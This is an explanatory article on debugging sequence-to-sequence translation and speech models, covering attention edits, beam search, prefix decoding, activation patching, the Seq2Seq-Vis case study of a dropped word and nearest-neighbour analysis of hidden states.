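# Interactive debugging of sequence-to-sequence models: editing inputs, attention and output prefixes during decoding

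## What does a sequence-to-sequence model do between input and output, and where can a person step in?

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one sequence and produces another, which may be longer or shorter. The standard use is translation, for example from German to English. Other uses include summarisation (long text to short text) and speech recognition (audio to text). The input sequence is called the *source* and the output sequence the *target*. Text is split into *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters.

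When a sequence-to-sequence model drops or invents a word, there is no single line of code to correct. The fault lies somewhere in the parameters, which are numbers set by training, and the vectors the model computes from them. In interactive debugging, a person investigates the fault by stopping or rerunning the model, changing one thing, and comparing the new output with the old. The person can change a source word, force the model to use a particular output word, or change a value inside the network. The conclusions they can draw from the comparison depend on which parts of the computation feed into which others.

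### From *Es wird dunkel* to *It gets dark*

*SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), which describes a visual debugging tool of the same name, divides the computation into five stages: encode, decode, attend, predict and search. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2019) gives the formulas for a German-English model. A reader can follow them using the short sentence *Es wird dunkel* ("It gets dark"), with each word as one token.

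The encoder converts the three source tokens into three vectors, the *encoder states* $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$. Each state belongs to one source position but also depends on the surrounding words. This context is needed because *wird* means "gets" in this sentence but "will" in *Es wird regnen* ("It will rain"). The encoder of Moradi and colleagues processes the sentence once in each direction, then joins the two vectors for each position. The state for *wird* therefore contains information about both *es* and *dunkel*.

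**Decode.** Suppose the model has already written *It gets*. The decoder summarises this prefix in another vector, the *decoder state* $s_t$, where $t$ is the position of the next token (here, the third). The decoder works only from left to right because later words do not exist yet.

**Attend.** The next step, *cross-attention*, links the two sides. A scoring function $a$ compares the decoder state with each encoder state, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into weights:

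$$\alpha_{ti} = \frac{\exp\big(a(s_t, h_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp\big(a(s_t, h_j)\big)}, \qquad a(s_t, h_i) = s_t^{\top} W_a h_i$$

Here $\alpha_{ti}$ is the weight on source position $i$ while the model is working on target token $t$, $m$ is the number of source tokens, and $W_a$ is a matrix of learned parameters. (Strobelt and colleagues describe a simpler score, the plain dot product of the two vectors.) The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. With invented scores of 0, 1 and 3 for *es*, *wird* and *dunkel*, the weights come to about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. A lead of two points in the score has become a weight more than seven times as large. The weights then serve to average the encoder states into a single *context vector*:

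$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_{ti}\, h_i$$

In the example the context vector is mostly the encoder state of *dunkel*, with a little of the other two mixed in.

**Predict.** The model now combines the decoder state with the context vector:

$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(s_t, c_t)\big)$$

The left side is the probability of each possible next token $y_t$, given the prefix $y_{<t}$ and the source $x$. The learned function $g$ produces a score for every token in the target vocabulary, which had 50,000 entries in the model of Moradi and colleagues, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. *Dark* might receive 0.7 and *late* 0.1, with the other tokens sharing the remaining 0.2.

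The network outputs only probabilities, so a separate search procedure has to pick the tokens. The obvious method is to take the most probable token every time, but this can lead to a dead end. In an example from Strobelt and colleagues, a model writes *an* and then needs a word that begins with a consonant. *Beam search* keeps several partial outputs going. At each step it extends each one with every possible next token, ranks the results by total probability, and keeps the best $K$. An output is complete when it reaches a special stop token. The *beam width* $K$ is a setting rather than a learned parameter, so a person can raise it without changing the probability that the model gives to any output.

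### One attention distribution or several hundred

The model of Moradi and colleagues is a recurrent network of the type known as LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent decoder passes a state along from token to token:

$$s_t = f(y_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, c_{t-1})$$

Each new decoder state depends on the previous token, decoder state and context vector. Source information therefore reaches the prediction directly through the current context vector and indirectly through the decoder state, which carries information from earlier context vectors. The model still computes only one attention distribution per output token. For *Es wird dunkel*, each distribution has three numbers, which a person can quickly read and overwrite by hand.

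The Transformer, the architecture of nearly all current models, does not use recurrence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes each decoder layer as masked self-attention, then cross-attention, then a feed-forward network. Masked self-attention lets each target position draw on the target positions before it, and the feed-forward network processes every position separately. Cross-attention does the same job as in the recurrent model, but its components have different names. The decoder's current vector yields a *query* $q$, each encoder state yields a *key* $k_i$ and a *value* $v_i$, and the weights are the softmax of $q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector. Cross-attention then uses these weights to average the values.

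Each decoder layer has its own cross-attention with several *heads*, which are parallel copies with their own learned matrices. A speech model in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (2025) has six decoder layers with eight heads each, so it computes 48 attention distributions for every token it writes. Among the text models in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues, 2025), the 2-billion-parameter decoder has 26 layers of eight heads, which makes 208 distributions per token, and the 9-billion-parameter decoder has 42 layers of 16 heads, which makes 672.

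An *attention edit* replaces the weights the model computed with weights that a person or a program has chosen. In a Transformer, unlike in an LSTM, the edit must also specify which layer and head to change. If it moves one head's attention away from *dunkel*, 207 other heads may still deliver the same information. The Transformer also has several decoder states at each position, one vector per layer. The vector after the last layer is closest to the recurrent model's $s_t$, because the model predicts from it, but by then the network has already mixed in the source information.

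Some recent designs merge self-attention and cross-attention. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) uses one module with a single softmax over source and target positions. The weights on the source no longer sum to 1, because the softmax divides the total between the source tokens and the prefix. Setting the weight on *dunkel* to zero and rescaling the rest therefore moves part of the freed weight to *It gets*, which changes how much the model relies on the source overall. The merger saved 6.5% of the parameters and lowered average benchmark performance by about 0.3 points. The team also tried keeping cross-attention in only one decoder layer out of six, which would have left far fewer distributions to inspect, but dropped the idea after performance fell by about 1.3 points.

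Large language models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen have no encoder or cross-attention. They process the source and output as one sequence, using self-attention. A person can still edit the words or the model's internal states, but no separate component connects the output to the source.

### Four places to step in

The model assigns a probability to a whole output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

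$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Each factor depends on the source and the prefix, but not on where the prefix came from, so *It gets* has the same effect on the third token whether the model wrote those words or a person typed them. Likewise, the sum that produces the context vector accepts any set of weights, and a layer will process any vector it receives from the layer below. Because the model writes one token at a time, a program can pause it between tokens, save everything computed so far, replace one item and let the model continue.

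| What the person changes | What stays as it was | What the model computes afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Source: *dunkel* becomes *hell* ("light") | The parameters; the output prefix, if the person forces it again | All encoder states and everything after them |
| Output prefix: *It gets* becomes *It grows* | The source, the encoder states, the decoder states before the new token | Decoder states, attention and predictions from the new token on |
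| Attention weights at one step | The source, the encoder states, the prefix, the decoder state behind the old weights | The context vector and the next-token distribution; later steps, unless the person shields them |
| Hidden state: one encoder or decoder vector | The source and prefix as text; all states computed earlier | Everything that depends on the replaced vector |

Editing the source sentence is the easiest intervention, but its effects are the least local. Each encoder state depends on its neighbours, so replacing *dunkel* also changes the vector for *wird*, and a change in the output might come from either vector.

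An attacker would also use this edit. An *adversarial input* is a source that someone has altered slightly to make the output go wrong. If an attacker swapped two letters in *dunkel* and so made the model write *It gets loud*, the misspelt sentence would be an adversarial input. Strobelt and colleagues recall a translation system that turned "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. That greeting was not an adversarial input, because nobody had altered it to cause the error.

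In *prefix decoding*, a person chooses the first output tokens and the model generates the rest. This leaves the source side unchanged, because the encoder runs once per sentence and the decoder reuses its states at every step. For example, a model forced to begin with *Night* might translate *Es wird dunkel* as *Night is falling*. That would show that the model can produce this translation once it has the first word, and that the obstacle was choosing that word.

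Edits further inside the model need more care because they affect later steps. In the recurrent model, the altered context vector enters the next decoder state. In a Transformer, later positions draw on the altered ones through self-attention. Moradi and colleagues prevented this by changing the attention weights for one output token at a time and keeping every later step as it would have been without the change. Their measurements therefore cover single predictions and do not show how a whole translation would have changed. Observing that requires letting the edit affect later steps, but then a difference five words later can no longer be attributed to the attention weights alone.

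A hidden state is a list of hundreds of numbers with no obvious meaning, so typing in new ones by hand is rarely useful. The usual method is *activation patching*, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Whisper-large-v3, an OpenAI speech recogniser with 32 encoder and 32 decoder layers, intervening on whole sublayers and on individual attention heads.

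### Where encoder-decoder models are in use

The best-known language models are decoder-only. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues say that encoder-decoder language models now receive hardly any research attention but remain common in practical applications because they run efficiently. They converted existing decoder-only Gemma 2 models into encoder-decoder ones, the T5Gemma family. After instruction tuning, the version with 2 billion parameters each in the encoder and decoder scored about seven points higher than the original 2-billion-parameter model. It has twice the parameters but needs a similar amount of computation per answer. The T5Gemma 2 models, openly released in December 2025, accept images as well as text and have from 270 million to 4 billion parameters each in the encoder and decoder.

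Translation systems use both encoder-decoder and decoder-only designs. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) describes one of each, both built at Meta. The encoder-decoder system, OMT-NLLB, translates from about 1,600 languages into 250, and its encoder derives from Llama 3, a decoder-only model. It is named after NLLB (No Language Left Behind), Meta's earlier encoder-decoder family for 200 languages. NLLB is several years old, but *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that it was by far the strongest system tested and recommends it as the default for languages with little training data.

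The design is strongest in speech recognition. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems as of March 2026, and 32% of the open models among them derive from Whisper. OpenAI has moved on to newer transcription products, according to The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*, but Whisper is still the model that others adapt and study. Speech recognisers differ in where a person can intervene. Of the 78 decoders that Srivastav and colleagues count in open models, 34 are faster types without cross-attention, and another 12 are language models attached to an audio encoder. Qwen2-Audio, which Glazer and colleagues also studied, is one of the latter kind, and its encoder's output goes in front of the text as a prefix.

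Cohere Transcribe, a conventional encoder-decoder with cross-attention, ranked first for English, with an average word error rate of 5.42% against 7.44% for Whisper-large-v3. More than 90% of its 2 billion parameters are in the encoder, so generating each token takes little computation (Cohere, 2026, *Introducing Cohere-transcribe*). Cohere released an Arabic version with the same architecture in July (Cohere, 2026, *Meet Cohere Transcribe Arabic*). The company advises users to filter out non-speech sounds before running the original model, because it tends to turn background noise into *hallucinations*, fluent text unrelated to the source.

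## How does an analyst trace one bad translation to a stage of the model?

Older translation software ran on explicit rules. When it made a mistake, an analyst could find the rule responsible, look up the examples behind it, and try other sentences to confirm the fault. In an interview for VentureBeat's *IBM, Harvard develop tool to tackle black box problem in AI translation*, Hendrik Strobelt of IBM Research compared this to looking something up in a phone book. He said it is hard to compile an equivalent reference for a network trained end to end. He and his colleagues at IBM and Harvard built Seq2Seq-Vis as a replacement.

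The tool's three goals follow the three steps of the older method. Strobelt and colleagues want a user to examine the model's decisions at each stage, connect them to training samples, and test alternatives. They have in mind a deployed model that scores well on average but fails badly on certain sentences. The user is someone who designs or trains such models and needs access to the model's internals and training data, which a customer of a translation service would not have.

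### What the tool displays and what a user can change

The upper half of the screen, the *translation view*, covers all five stages. Lines connect the source words to the target words, and a thicker line means a larger attention weight. To reduce clutter, the tool leaves out the weakest quarter of the lines for each target word. Each target word has a list below it of the most probable candidates for that position, with bars for their probabilities. The tree of partial outputs that beam search considered appears below these lists.

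The lower half, the *neighbourhood view*, presents the hidden states through examples. An early design plotted the states' values as line charts along the sentence, but the experts who tried it rejected the charts as too noisy. For the final version, the team ran the model on 50,000 training sentences in advance and stored the states. For any state in the current translation, the tool finds the twenty closest stored ones and lists the sentences they came from, with the matching word in red. The user can shift the red highlight one word to the right to see what came next in each sentence. A two-dimensional map also shows the current sentence's states as a path.

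To let users make edits, the team had to extend the Python version of OpenNMT, the open-source translation toolkit that runs the model. It now returns the hidden states, attention weights and search beams along with the translation. The team also added two kinds of request, one for prefix decoding and one for attention edits at a single target position. The user can click a candidate word to force it, type a new source or target sentence, or click a source word repeatedly to give it more attention.

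After each change, the tool displays the old and new runs together. Strobelt and colleagues demonstrate this with a small model that reads dates letter by letter and rewrites them in a standard format. When the user changes *March 21, 2000* to *May 21, 2000*, the attention for the month digit moves from the letters *r* and *c* to the letter *y*. Both names begin with *Ma*, so the model cannot use those two letters to distinguish the months. The paths of the encoder states run close together, separate around the letters that differ and then rejoin.

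### The lost *dunkel*

The main case study uses a German-English model trained on a small dataset, IWSLT '14. The source sentence is *Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird*, which should become *The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets*. The model outputs *The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets*. This translation omits *dunkel* ("dark"). It also makes *journeys* singular, but the analyst does not pursue that error. She treats each of the five stages as a possible cause and checks them in order.

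The analyst first checks the encoder. If it had encoded *dunkel* incorrectly, its state for that word should lie among the states of unrelated words. Most of the twenty nearest training examples contain *dunkel* or a variant of it, so the encoder seems to have handled the word correctly. Strobelt and colleagues regard the few exceptions, such as *db*, as artifacts that might justify cleaning the training data.

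To check the decoder, the analyst looks at its states at *gets* and *streets*, because *dark* could sensibly follow either word (*when it gets dark in the streets* or *when it gets to the streets turning dark*). The two states are close together and share neighbours. When she shifts the highlight one word to the right, she finds *dark*, *darker* and *darkness*. States like these therefore came just before the missing word in the training data, so she considers a decoder fault unlikely.

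Strobelt and colleagues also reject, "with high probability", the hypothesis that attention was on the wrong source word, because the line to *dunkel* at the step after *gets* is very thick.

The model does make a mistake in its list of candidates for the next word, where it gives *to* a slightly higher probability than the correct word, *dark*. The two probabilities are close, though, and Strobelt and colleagues argue that beam search should correct this kind of local mistake, because *dark* leads to a more probable sentence overall.

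The only stage left is the beam search, and the tree shows that it never considered *dark*. The analyst concludes that the beam was too narrow and that a larger $K$ would probably have kept the right word. This is a search error if the model gives the full sentence with *dark* a higher score than the sentence it produced.

Finally, she clicks *dark* in the candidate list. The tool forces the search through that word, and the model produces the correct translation. She can now record the case with its most likely cause and a local fix, and look for a general fix later.

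A companion workshop paper by Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), *Debugging Sequence-to-Sequence Models with SEQ2SEQ-VIS*, retells the case and sorts faults into three classes:

- **Representation errors:** the encoder or decoder misrepresents a word in its context.
- **Alignment errors:** attention focuses on the wrong word.
- **Decoding errors:** the prediction step assigns the wrong probabilities, or beam search fails to include the correct solution.

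The loss of *dunkel* is a decoding error whether the analyst attributes it to the prediction or the search, but the repairs differ. For a search error, a developer can widen the beam in seconds, whereas correcting the predicted probabilities means changing the model, usually by training it further.

### Weak points in the elimination

Diagnosis by elimination is sound if exactly one stage is at fault and each check would have caught a fault in the stage it tests. The case study establishes neither condition. The analyst inspects twenty sentences, or the thickness of a line, and decides that what they see looks right. There is no threshold for passing, and Strobelt and colleagues do not report how often a faulty state would pass this inspection.

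The prediction stage failed, because the model ranked the wrong word first. The analyst excused this because a later stage should have made up for it. Her earlier verdicts are also hard to reconcile with the ranking, since the prediction step uses only the decoder state and the context vector. Either the function that combines these inputs was at fault, or one of them lacked something that she could not see.

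The successful repair shows that the model can complete the translation once it has *dark*, but it does not show why the model failed to choose that word either. By forcing *dark*, she supplied the missing information. The rest of the sentence, *in the streets*, translates *auf den Straßen*, so a model whose encoder had lost *dunkel* completely might have finished it just as well.

The high probability of *dark* is better evidence that information about the source word reached the decoder. But *dark* often follows *it gets* in English, and the decoder may have assigned it a high probability for that reason alone. The analyst could check by replacing *dunkel* with *hell* ("light") in the source and seeing whether the probability of *dark* falls.

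Several stages may also contribute to one error. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, examined an image-captioning system with three separately trained components. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the list into 500 candidate captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chooses one. For one picture, the system chose *A blender sitting on top of a cake*, although there was no blender. The detector had listed "blender" with a low score of 0.57, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had picked a caption containing a doubtful word. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) concludes from this example that no component worked perfectly or compensated enough for the others.

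The *dunkel* case looks similar. The translation failed because *to* and *dark* were nearly tied and the beam was too narrow to keep both. Either problem alone would have done little harm, since a wide enough beam keeps both words and a narrow one still keeps the right word if it is well ahead.

Correcting one component can even make the output worse. In another example from Nushi and colleagues, the detector wrongly listed *computer* for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After someone corrected the list, the language model wrote a caption about a person rather than the bear, because it assigned a low probability to a bear with glasses.

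Nushi and colleagues therefore measured the effect of fixes instead of judging the components by eye. Crowdworkers corrected one component's output, the rest of the system ran on the corrected version, and workers rated the new captions. Across 1,000 images, correcting the detector's output raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 68.0%. Correcting the language model's output raised it to 59.3%, correcting the reranker's raised it to 73.6%, and correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker.

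The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points gained by fixing everything, so on average the components interacted less than the striking examples suggest. The method ranked the components well across a thousand pictures, which is easier than explaining one bad caption.

### Stages that learn together

Unlike the captioning components, which exchange words that a person can read and correct, an encoder and decoder exchange vectors and are trained together. Dalmia, Mohamed and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Encoder-Decoder Modularity in Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, tested how much this training makes the two depend on each other. They trained two speech recognisers that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters, and then swapped the encoders. They also built recognisers whose encoders had to pass on scores for a fixed vocabulary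 of word pieces instead of unrestricted vectors.

| What the encoder passes to the decoder | Word error rate of the two original models | After exchanging encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted vectors | 8.5%, 8.5% | 569.0%, 597.2% |
| Logarithms of the probabilities | 8.0%, 8.0% | 61.4%, 55.2% |
| Probabilities | 8.7%, 8.8% | 9.0%, 8.6% |
| The 20 most probable pieces, in order | 8.4%, 8.6% | 8.6%, 8.5% |

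(The word error rate counts inserted words, so it can exceed 100%.)

The collapse in the first row may just mean that the two encoders hold the same information in different numerical formats, and each decoder has learned only one of them. But this limits what the analyst can conclude about *dunkel*, because she compared its encoder state with other states from the same encoder. That comparison can show that the encoder gives similar words similar states, but not that the decoder uses those states correctly.

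The second row is more troubling because the encoders were no longer interchangeable. It uses logarithms, which preserve differences between unlikely word pieces that ordinary probabilities reduce to almost nothing. This extra information lowered the error rate to 8.0%, but Dalmia and colleagues explain that the decoder had come to rely on specific patterns of error in the encoder's less likely outputs. A decoder like this can produce the right word from a flawed input, so correcting the input might break the output.

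When the encoder passes on readable word pieces, developers can also measure its errors separately. In one of the modular recognisers, the encoder's output had an error rate of 11.0%, which the decoder reduced to 8.3%. *LegoNN* (2022) applied the same idea to translation. Its best modular model scored 0.8 points below an ordinary encoder-decoder on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. There is no such measurement of the encoder's errors for an ordinary model like the one in the *dunkel* case.

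Experiments on a trained model's internal components do not always identify the faulty stage either. Glazer and colleagues collected 153 sentences in which Whisper had replaced an unexpected spoken word with a more plausible one, such as *rice* for *lice* in "white lice". They disrupted individual components with activations from a recording of white noise. This restored the spoken word in 136 cases. The encoder allowed 130 of these repairs and the decoder 126, so about 120 errors could be repaired through either. Some repairs may be luck, since the team tried every component, but with this much overlap, a successful repair in the decoder does not prove that the encoder was sound.

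Breaking a stage on purpose leads to a similar difficulty. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed one encoder block at a time in two speech recognisers that lack cross-attention. They measured how often the transcript diverged completely from the correct text, which in nearly all cases meant that the two shared no four-word sequence. Bypassing the final block raised this rate by 94 to 99 percentage points in one model and 42 to 88 in the other, depending on the recording conditions. Bypassing a middle block raised it by at most 8.5 points.

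The final block is necessary for a usable transcript. But when a language model judged 354 outputs from the team's interventions, it found none of the fluent, invented text that makes hallucinations dangerous. The damaged recognisers produced garbled or repetitive text, so Sayed and colleagues do not claim that natural hallucinations originate in the final block.

### The case for looking stage by stage

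Strobelt and colleagues argue that the model preserves "some separations of concerns", though they accept that its stages are hard to separate. For example, the encoder works mainly with the source language and the decoder with the target language.

The argument is strongest for the search. Beam width does not affect the model's probabilities, so the search is much more clearly separate from the network than the network's parts are from one another. The conclusion about *dunkel* depends on this separation, so the analyst could test that conclusion directly by rerunning the sentence with a larger $K$.

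Some faults inside the network are local too. Glazer and colleagues also studied 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself endlessly. Replacing the cross-attention output in decoder layer 23 with activations from a clean recording stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and doing so in layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Replacing the outputs of self-attention and the feed-forward networks in the same way had no measurable effect. The team could trace the fault to cross-attention because they compared the same kind of intervention across all the components.

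Seq2Seq-Vis allows firmer checks than the ones in the *dunkel* case, where the analyst judged attention by the thickness of a line. She could instead move all the attention at the step after *gets* onto *dunkel*. If the model still ranked *to* first, she could rule out too little attention to *dunkel* as the cause.

Strobelt and colleagues call the search error only the most likely cause and propose adding the case to "a list of well-described bugs". The entry for *dunkel* would contain the source sentence, the step where the translation went wrong, the two competing words and the forced word that repaired it. Developers could rerun the sentence after widening the beam or retraining the model, so the entry would be useful even if the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

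## What do the nearest neighbours of a hidden state reveal?

Seq2Seq-Vis helps analysts interpret a hidden state by finding training sentences that put the model into a similar state. In the *dunkel* case, the analyst used this kind of evidence to rule out both the encoder and the decoder as the source of the error. The value of such evidence depends on what makes two states similar and on whether similar states lead to similar output.

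### From one state to twenty sentences

Strobelt and colleagues index the states and context vectors from their 50,000 stored training sentences with Faiss, an open-source library for fast searches among large numbers of vectors. When a user selects a state $q$, the tool looks for the stored states $r$ that have the largest dot product with it:

$$q \cdot r = \sum_i q_i r_i = \lVert q \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert \cos\theta$$

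Here $\lVert q \rVert$ and $\lVert r \rVert$ are the lengths of the two vectors and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The twenty states with the largest products form the *neighbourhood* of $q$, and the user reads the sentences they came from.

The stored sentences can be a small sample of the training data. One of the team's German-English models was trained on 3.96 million sentence pairs, so 50,000 stored sentences would be about 1.3% of its training data. A word that is missing from the neighbourhood may still be common in the training set.

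The tool places all the states of the current sentence and their neighbours on a two-dimensional map, using a method such as t-SNE, which is designed to keep nearby points close together. A line called the *trajectory* joins the sentence's states in order. Neighbours appear as dots, which are larger when several of the sentence's states share them. Because long trajectories are hard to follow, the tool also lays a three-by-three grid over the map and shows, for each word, a small picture of the cell that contains its state.

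### March or May, *he* and *spoke*, Stuttgart

In a model that rewrites dates letter by letter, Strobelt and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of the encoder state at the letter *a* in *May*. The neighbours were split almost equally between *May* and *March*, and they conclude that the model had not yet distinguished the two months. An even split is correct for an encoder that reads only from left to right, because both months begin with *Ma*. If the encoder reads in both directions, its state at *a* should already contain some information about the *y*, so an even split would be a reason to investigate further.

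The second example comes from the model with 3.96 million training pairs. In the German source sentence, *er* ("he") is near the beginning of a clause and the verb *gesprochen* ("spoken") is at the end, but the verb must come much earlier in English. When the user selects the decoder state at *he* and moves the red highlight one word forward, the neighbours show various translations of *sprechen* ("to speak"). On the map, the states at *he* and *spoke* are close together.

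The model predicts the next word from the decoder state, so the state should contain information about that word. Many English verbs can follow *he*, so if the neighbours all relate to speaking, information about *gesprochen* has very probably already reached the decoder state. The attention weights support this, since some of the attention at *he* goes to *gesprochen*.

In the third example, an under-trained English-German model writes *in Stuttgart in Stuttgart*. The trajectory forms a loop because the decoder state returns to almost the same region after each repetition. This may explain why the model repeats itself. If the state after the second *in* is nearly the same as after the first, the model will make nearly the same prediction and write *Stuttgart* again. But the repetition could also cause the loop, because the decoder reads its own output and the same words tend to produce similar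 states. Strobelt and colleagues offer prefix decoding as a short-term fix and leave preventing such cycles to further research.

The neighbours can also show a gap in the vocabulary. In a sentence containing the word *seq2seq*, the attention was correct, but the encoder states nearest to that word's state belonged to other words missing from the model's dictionary. The model represented *seq2seq* mostly as a generic unknown word, with little information specific to it.

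### Shared meaning and shared grammar

When the analyst checked *dunkel*, she expected the same word or a variant of it among the neighbours. In *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Ghader and Monz (2019) measured how far neighbours share a word's meaning. They trained a recurrent model and a Transformer in both directions between English and German and ran them on 100,000 held-out sentences. For each word occurrence, they found the ten nearest encoder states by cosine similarity (the $\cos\theta$ in the formula above).

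First, they counted how many of these neighbours were also neighbours of the word's *embedding*, the fixed vector that represents the word before the encoder adds context. Second, they counted how many were listed as the word's synonyms, opposites, or broader or narrower terms in WordNet or its German counterpart, which are dictionaries of word relations. Third, they compared the grammatical structure around each word with the structure around its neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1.

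| Neighbours of an encoder state | Recurrent, English-German | Transformer, English-German | Recurrent, German-English | Transformer, German-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also neighbours of the word's embedding | 18% | 37% | 24% | 33% |
| Related in WordNet | 24% | 67% | 51% | 74% |
| Grammatical similarity | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The Transformer's neighbours are much more often related in meaning, while the recurrent model's are slightly more alike in grammar. In the recurrent model, 29% of neighbours were related in WordNet for the layers that read backwards, compared with 18% for those that read forwards. The share of related neighbours also fell from the fifth word of a sentence onwards in the recurrent model, but not in the Transformer.

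A list of unrelated words is therefore weak evidence of an encoder fault, especially in a recurrent model. The words may share a grammatical role or occur in similar contexts. An analyst needs to know what a normal neighbourhood looks like for that model and kind of word before calling one abnormal.

### Translating from the neighbours alone

If similar states lead to similar output, it should be possible to predict the next word from the neighbours. Khandelwal, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation*, built a translation method on this idea, known as kNN-MT. The model runs over a collection of human translations, and for every target position the method stores the decoder's internal vector together with the word that the human translator wrote next. During a new translation, it retrieves the 64 stored vectors $r_j$ closest to the current one, $s_t$, and turns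 their next words $w_j$ into probabilities:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \sum_{j\,:\,w_j = y_t} \exp\!\left(\frac{-\lVert r_j - s_t \rVert^2}{T}\right)$$

Each neighbour votes for its own next word, and closer neighbours have more weight. The *temperature* $T$ sets how quickly this weight falls with distance. The method then mixes the vote with the model's own prediction:

$$p = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}} + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{model}}$$

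Suppose the prefix is *It gets* and its three neighbours, at squared distances of 10, 20 and 30, are followed by *dark*, *dark* and *late*. With $T = 10$, the votes give *dark* a probability of about 0.91. If the model's own probability for *dark* is 0.7 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the combined probability is about 0.8.

The method improved a strong German-English Transformer without any further training. With a store of 770 million tokens from the model's own training data, its BLEU score on news rose from 37.6 to 39.1. The model had already learned from these sentences, so the gain came from looking them up. On medical, legal, computing, religious and subtitle texts, which were new to the model, a separate store for each subject raised the average score from 33.8 to 42.6, and a combined store raised it to 43.0. The store of news data added only about one point on these texts, so most of the improvement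 depended on relevant examples.

Khandelwal and colleagues also turned off the model's own prediction ($\lambda = 1$) and read the neighbours. For one sentence about taming the military, all the retrieved examples were followed by *military*. Several came from phrases such as *control over the military*, but they described different countries and centuries. Closeness here reflected the local phrase more than the topic. Even a name missing from the store could be assembled from the neighbours. For *Haysom*, the first half came from names such as *Hayes* and *Haydn*, and the second from *Grissom* and *Folsom*.

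These results support the reading of *he* and *spoke*, because they confirm that nearby decoder states tend to have the same next word. The best temperatures were 10 or 100, which spread the weight over many examples. A temperature of 1 gave much worse translations because it put too much weight on the closest match. For a user of Seq2Seq-Vis, agreement among the twenty sentences is therefore stronger evidence than the first sentence, which means little by itself. The stored words come from human translations, so the neighbours indicate what a translator would write, which may differ from what the model would write.

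Searching billions of vectors made translation about a hundred times slower. *Nearest Neighbor Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes this as too slow for practical use, and does the search beforehand so that the model can learn from the results. *Simple and Scalable Nearest Neighbor Machine Translation* (2023) builds the store dynamically and adapts the retrieval. *What Knowledge Is Needed?* (2022) examines which stored examples a model needs when it translates text on a new subject, which also matters for explaining a translation from its neighbours.

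### When the nearest states are not similar

kNN-MT ranks neighbours by distance, whereas Seq2Seq-Vis ranks them by dot product, which also rewards length. Take a state $q = (0.5, 0.1)$. An exact copy of it has a dot product of 0.26 with $q$, but the state $(0.9, 0.9)$, which points in a quite different direction, has 0.54 and so ranks higher.

In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared similarity measures on classifiers for images, text and tables. For each prediction, they retrieved the training example with the most similar last hidden state and checked whether it belonged to the predicted class. It did in 88% of cases with Euclidean distance and 89% with cosine similarity, but in only 58% with the dot product. Methods based on dot products tended to select the same few examples with very long vectors, whatever the input. An LSTM limits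 each entry of its state to between −1 and 1, so vector lengths can vary less than in other networks, but the ranking can still go wrong, as the example above shows. Dividing every vector by its length before the search removes the problem.

Cosine similarity can depend on only a few of a hidden state's entries. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied four Transformer language models, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose states have 768 entries. In the later layers, between one and five entries dominated the similarity. In XLNet's final layer, one entry averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero. With the dominant entry removed, the new similarities accounted for less than 3% of the variation in the old ones. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

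These entries had no comparable influence on what the models predicted. They were strongly related to punctuation and to a word's position in the text, so two states could look alike for reasons that had little to do with the output. Standardising each entry, by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, corrects this. An LSTM's states are bounded and cannot reach a value like 180, so the problem is more of a concern when applying the neighbourhood method to a Transformer.

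Some hidden states, called *hubs*, are among the nearest neighbours of many others. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, distances between points tend to be similar. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with random points in 300 dimensions, where most distances are around 25 and none are below 20. A point slightly nearer the centre than the rest then becomes a hub, although it is far from all the others.

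Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs among 50,000 short text passages in five large language models. They counted a passage as a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. When they compared the models' final states by Euclidean distance, hubs were neighbours of passages with unrelated meanings. Hubs also appeared in the models' own comparison of a state with the possible next tokens, but these were frequent words such as *the* and were often correct guesses. They recommend correcting for hubs in any analysis that compares states.

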